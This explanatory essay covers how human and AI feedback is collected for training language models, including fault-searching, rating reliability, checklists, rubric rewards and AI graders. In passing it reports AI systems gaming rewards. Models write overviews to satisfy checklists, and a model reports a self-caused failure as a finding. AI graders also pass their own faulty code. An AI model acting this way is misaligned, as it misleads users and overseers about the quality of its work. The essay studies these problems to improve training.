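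Annotators would then reject any answer with a confirmed serious fault and rank the rest. A preference alone doesn't show whether the preferred answer was acceptable, and in PKU-SafeRLHF many preferred answers were unsafe. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) similarly argues that people may prefer system X's answers in most comparisons and still be right to choose system Y, if X occasionally fails catastrophically.

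They also show that averaging scores can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a reader's true opinion of an answer can fall anywhere from 0 to 5, but the form accepts only whole numbers and the reader rounds up. System X's answers are all worth 3.0 and get a 3. Half of system Y's are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. Y wins with an average score of 3.5 to X's 3, although Y's answers are worth only 2.6 on average. Direct ranking avoids this particular problem.

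Annotators will agree less when they rank only the acceptable answers, because those answers will be more alike. A developer who sees agreement fall after adding the screening step shouldn't conclude that the annotators have become careless.

### A worked case

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 answers, of which 400 contain one serious fault each and 600 are sound. A searcher has a 30% chance of noticing each fault, roughly the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers reported planted errors, and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of the sound answers. A checker confirms 90% of the real faults and 20% of the false alarms. Searching an answer takes ten minutes, and checking a reported fault takes two. Everyone's mistakes are independent, and when there are three checkers, the majority decides.

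| | One searcher | Three searchers | Three searchers, one checker | Three searchers, three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers caught (of 400) | 120 | 263 | 237 | 255 |
| Sound answers rejected (of 600) | 30 | 86 | 18 | 9 |
| Faulty answers accepted | 280 | 137 | 163 | 145 |
| Hours of work | 167 | 500 | 512 | 535 |

Adding two searchers more than doubles the number of faulty answers caught but nearly triples the number of sound answers rejected. Searchers often find the same real faults, but their false alarms are mostly about different answers. One checker removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses 26 real faults. Three checkers recover most of those faults, and their work adds only 7% to the hours because they don't have to search.

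Searching for faults is still the weak point. Even with three searchers and three checkers, about a fifth of the accepted answers are faulty. If an AI critic detected 60% of the faults independently of the three searchers, the number of missed faults would fall from 137 to about 55. The gain would be smaller if the critic missed the same difficult faults as the searchers.

Missed faults may also matter more than false alarms. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which rewarding a bad answer by mistake often did more harm to training than failing to reward a good one. If so, developers should spend any extra money first on searching for faults.

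### What averaging buys

Ratings improve in a different way. If several people rate the same answers independently, their random errors partly cancel. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

It follows from splitting the variation in one person's scores into a share r that reflects real differences between the answers and a share 1 − r that is noise. Averaging k raters leaves the first share alone and divides the noise by k. With a single-rater reliability of 0.34, the average for journal reviewers, three raters reach:

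3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.02 / 1.68 = 0.61

Five raters reach 0.72, and it takes eight to reach 0.80. These figures follow mathematically, provided the raters' errors are independent.

The next table compares the labour needed for the same 1,000 answers, assuming that reading and rating one answer takes five minutes and comparing two takes ten.

| Method | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison for each of 500 pairs | 83 | One person's preference for each pair |
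| One rating per answer | 83 | Scores with a reliability of 0.34 |
| Three ratings per answer | 250 | Scores with a reliability of 0.61 |
| Eight ratings per answer | 667 | Scores with a reliability of 0.80 |
| Three searches per answer and three checks per reported fault | 535 | 255 of 400 faulty answers caught, with reasons |

Finding faults takes a lot of time, but it shows developers what went wrong, which they can't learn from a score of 6. The times used here are invented, and they matter a great deal. In the study of English-to-Russian translations, one group of annotators took more than four times as long as another under nearly the same rules, so developers should time their own annotators before choosing a method.

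Developers don't always need a reliable score for each answer. A reward model learns from thousands of answers, so one annotator's random mistake has little effect if other annotators judge similar answers correctly. With a fixed budget, it may be better to collect one judgement on each of many answers than eight judgements on each of a few. But a company that uses the judgements to test its reward model, or to decide whether to release a particular answer, needs several people to judge each answer.

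### When every annotator makes the same mistake

Averaging can't remove a mistake that most annotators share. The Spearman–Brown formula treats such a mistake as a real difference between answers, because it measures only whether raters' scores correlate. If every rater gives an extra point for a confident tone, confident answers will reliably score higher.

Training then amplifies the mistake. Developers usually train the system to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before. At the ideal solution to that problem, the odds of one kind of answer against another become:

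new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and 0.1 is a common choice. Suppose the system invents a citation in 5% of its answers and the answers are otherwise equally good. One annotator in five notices the invented citation and prefers the other answer, while the other four miss it and split evenly. So 60% prefer the honest answer, which gives it a lead of 0.41 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β at 0.1, training divides the odds of an invented citation by about 58, and the rate falls from 5% to 0.1%.

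Now suppose nobody checks the citations, and 60% of annotators prefer the answer with the invented one because it looks better supported. The gap is the same size but reversed, and the share of answers with invented citations rises from 5% to 75%.

In both cases, two annotators would agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A developer who looked only at agreement couldn't tell the training run that nearly eliminates the fault from the one that makes it the norm. The outcome depends on which side the majority is on, and if the majority is wrong, hiring more annotators would only make the wrong result more certain. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, so the changes would probably be smaller, but they would go in the same direction.

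Training can also exploit gaps in fault labels. If no one searching for faults notices invented citations, the system is never penalized for them, and they will become more common if they help answers rank well. The most worrying faults are therefore those that make an answer more attractive, such as errors stated in an assertive tone, which crowd workers missed more often.

### Choosing the labels people agree on

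Developers could try to protect themselves by keeping only the labels with the highest agreement. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated figure learning to stand, walk and run. Fifty people compared each pair of video clips, and the majority's choice became the label. The researchers then trained the figure on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest or 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means that the figure did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

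| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 that people agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 that people agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the pairs with the highest agreement worked less well than training on random pairs for standing and walking, and about equally well for running. The high-agreement pairs were probably the easiest, and a system can learn only what is already obvious from such pairs. Similarly, Gooding and Mansoor found that a mix of easy and disputed pairs of summaries produced the most accurate reward model.

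The experiment doesn't show that careless labelling is harmless, because each pair received 50 votes and a majority that large a group produces will usually be right even when individuals disagree a lot. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the better clip, for example, the majority will choose it about nine times in ten. Metcalf and colleagues therefore tested which comparisons to keep after averaging had already removed most of the noise. Simulated walking is also very different from writing, so the result is best taken as a warning that higher agreement needn't produce a better system.

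Agreement rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, as the figure's movements became easier to compare. But by the end, figures trained on human labels had fallen behind those trained on labels calculated from the true reward. The figure that people had trained to walk was running instead, with both feet off the ground.

### Planting faults to see what people miss

Annotators can agree with one another and still miss the same faults. To check for this, a developer could add known faults to a small share of the answers each week, without telling the annotators which answers were changed, and track how many faults they find. If they find 20 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54%. If they find 80 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%.

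Medical journals have used planted errors in one-off experiments, but the case for using them as an ongoing check on feedback for AI training rests on argument rather than direct tests. The share of planted errors that annotators catch depends on which errors the developer chooses, since they can be easier or harder to find than real ones. Changes in that share over time are therefore more informative than the share itself, as long as the planted errors stay equally difficult. Real errors that users reported after release would be good ones to plant, because annotators have already missed them once.

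Developers can also plant the same fault in two versions of an answer, one cautious and one assertive. If annotators find the fault less often in the assertive version, the labels are biased towards a confident tone. Developers should remove all the planted answers before training.

### From fault labels to rewards

Several training methods already make separate use of fault judgements. *Safe RLHF*, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The AI system then learns to maximise:

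helpfulness − λ × harm

Training raises λ, the weight on harm, whenever average harm is above a set limit. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and answer B scores 2 and 0. With λ at 0.2, A wins 2.6 to 2, but with λ at 1, B wins 2 to 1. With a single preference label, annotators would each have to make that trade-off in their own way. Because the limit applies to the average, many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones, so it is less strict than a rule that rejects each harmful answer.

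For mathematics, annotators can label each step of a solution and stop at the first wrong one. This breaks a long search for errors into short checks, and the reward model learns where the reasoning failed, not only that the final answer was wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that a model trained on step labels was better at picking correct solutions than one trained on final answers. The method suits work with steps that someone can verify, so it would be harder to apply to an essay.

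*Rule-based rewards*, which OpenAI described in 2024, break a policy into short statements, such as "the answer lectures the user". An AI grader decides whether each statement is true of an answer. The method then adds a weighted sum of these verdicts to a helpfulness score. People write the rules and label some examples, so they make far fewer judgements than if they compared every pair of answers.

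Rubric rewards extend this idea to criteria written for each request. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies them to subjects where no program can verify the answer. Most rubrics, however, mainly reward what a response contains rather than the absence of faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies about 76% of HealthBench's criteria as rewarding the presence of something and 22% as rewarding the absence of something. In the paper's own rubrics, the figures are 90% and 9%.

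A criterion such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance" can catch an omission, because an answer that leaves this out will fail it. Omissions are among the hardest faults for judges to notice when they look for problems without a list, but with a written criterion they can check for them directly. However, a system can satisfy many such criteria by adding more material, whether or not it helps.

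### Checklists against preferences

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared the two kinds of feedback directly. The researchers collected 130,000 real requests. For each request, they showed a large AI model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers of varying quality, then had it write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote two answers to each request. A larger model scored both answers on every checklist item, and short programs checked simple requirements, such as whether a word appeared. The researchers treated the answer with the higher weighted average score as the preferred one, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item. They repeated the training with other ways of choosing the preferred answer, including Skywork, a leading reward model, and the same larger model scoring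 answers without a checklist.

| Benchmark | No further training | Skywork reward model | Large model, no checklist | Large model with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| IFEval (whole requests, lenient scoring) | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| Arena-Hard (adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 50.3 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
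| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

The title overstates the result. Checklists did best on the three benchmarks that measure how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, but the reward model did better on the two that measure which answer a judge prefers. Each method did better on the tests most like its own form of feedback. The last two columns are better evidence for checklists, because the same model did the scoring in both and the checklist improved the result on all five benchmarks.

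Checklists also worked better when the large model wrote them after reviewing flawed answers. Training with checklists written from the request alone gave scores of 72.8 on FollowBench and 74.3 on IFEval, and the IFEval score was slightly worse than with no further training. This supports searching for faults before writing the criteria. However, no people judged the answers, so the experiment compares forms of feedback and doesn't test whether human annotators would apply checklists reliably.

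The researchers also measured how often each scorer agreed with existing preference labels. Skywork matched 90% of the labels for difficult conversations and 93% for safety, while the checklists matched 81% and 71%. Yet training with the checklists worked better on three of the five benchmarks, so closer agreement with the labels did not guarantee a better system. The checklists' low safety score is a weakness. One likely cause is that a checklist drawn from a harmful request would reward the system for complying. The researchers don't offer checklists as a substitute for safety training.

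Results from 2026 on rubrics are mixed. *RubricOpt* (2026) trained models on ordinary preference pairs and their labels, but added a rubric alongside both answers. Compared with training on the same pairs without a rubric, this improved some results and worsened others, depending on the model and the data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) built a reward from a weighted sum of rubric scores and compared its rankings with those of five conventional reward models. For answers from two of the three AI model families, the rubric reward agreed with the conventional ones about as well as they agreed with one another, but for the third, the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.45. Rubrics evidently don't always lead to a different ranking, though agreement between reward models doesn't show that any of them is right.

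### Gaming the list

A system trained on a checklist may learn to satisfy the list instead of the user, a problem known as reward hacking. In early tests for the checklist experiment, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added one requirement to every list: the answer must address the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. Applying this requirement is much closer to judging overall quality than to checking for a specific fault.

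*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found weaker effects with HealthBench's criteria than with its own, and links the difference to HealthBench's better balance between things to include and things to avoid. This is some support for including faults as well as required content in rubrics, although the two sets of criteria also differed in other ways.

Adding up item scores can also hide a serious fault. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI systems on real work from Epoch AI, using the standards it expects of its employees. The best two systems met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI still counts this as failure because it would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding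 about the models it was testing. A system that makes such an error could meet most of the other criteria and still mislead readers. A confirmed serious fault should therefore lead to rejection, not just a lower score.

### How far to trust AI graders

AI graders make it affordable to apply long checklists to thousands of answers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) recommend using them to replace or supplement nonexpert human graders, because AI graders are about as accurate and far cheaper. They advise developers to test grading one item at a time, which may suit smaller models and long lists, against giving the grader the whole rubric at once.

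Consistency is a poor reason to trust an AI grader. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on a Cambridge-led study in which three AI models marked 761 undergraduate papers from three British universities. The models' marks barely changed when they graded a paper again, but they matched the degree class human examiners awarded only about half the time. All three models gave higher marks to papers with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. Averaging a hundred marks from such a grader would not remove its bias toward long papers.

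The models also marked excellent papers down and weak papers up, but a second human examiner would do the same to some extent, because some of the highest marks are partly luck. If two examiners' marks both average 62 and correlate at 0.6, a paper that one marks at 75 will get about 70 from the other, on average.

AI graders can also be lenient with their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied this with programming problems, using automatic tests to establish the correct verdict on every item. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass its own failing code as failing code from an unrelated model. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of all items correctly and seldom passed other models' failing code.

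When a model rates its own code too highly, the cause may be a repeated error more than favouritism. If the model misinterpreted the problem when it wrote the code, it could misinterpret it again when judging. The effect on training is the same, since a system that grades itself will reward its own misinterpretations.

Models' bias towards their own answers was weaker when they checked separate criteria than when they compared two answers. On HealthBench, where the reference was the majority verdict of five AI judges, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to be too generous to itself as to unrelated models. Five of the 12 judges seemed stricter with themselves. Criteria that penalise a fault were especially prone to the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of AI judges from different companies reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. Developers should therefore at least avoid using one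 model as both the writer and the only checker.

Epoch AI found the same tendency in a later round of tests on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, and that models preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 when graded by hand, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of automatic benchmarks. A developer who relied only on the index would have missed that gap.

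Training against an AI grader may widen such gaps. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one person's impression, but we would expect a system trained on a grader's verdicts to behave this way. People should keep grading a random sample of answers themselves, including some that the AI grader passed.

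### Why faults are not enough

If training penalizes faults but doesn't reward merit, an AI system will learn to say little. Suppose a council asks one how to cut the cost of its street lighting. One answer makes 12 specific claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so it has a 46% chance of containing at least one fault. Another makes two safe remarks and recommends consulting an expert, with a 10% chance of a fault. If only faults count, the second answer will usually win, although the council learns almost nothing from it.

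Training on preferences discourages evasive answers because people dislike them, as the low ratings for refusals in Hosking and colleagues' study suggest. Developers can also count an unhelpful refusal or a missing recommendation as a fault, but then someone has to anticipate everything a good answer should include.

Fault labels are also little help in judging which of two acceptable answers is better. *LexReward* (2026), a project on Chinese legal AI, found that rubrics often gave identical scores to answers of different quality. It then turned the rubric scores into preference pairs and trained reward models on them, in the hope that the models would learn finer distinctions than the rubrics made.

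When a reward simply adds up points, an answer that meets one set of criteria can tie with an answer that meets a completely different set. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving more weight to criteria that distinguish between the system's current answers, as an examiner might ignore a question that everyone got right. This raised the average score by a modest 1.7 points over a standard training method, but the method still can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions.

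Overall judgements can capture qualities that a list of faults misses. Translation annotators' overall scores contained useful information that the errors they marked did not. When Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a chart in Epoch's house style, the result was too crowded to communicate effectively, while a human designer's chart was clean and simple. A reviewer could add "too crowded" to the list of faults afterwards, but a chart can avoid every fault on the list and still be dull or hard to remember.
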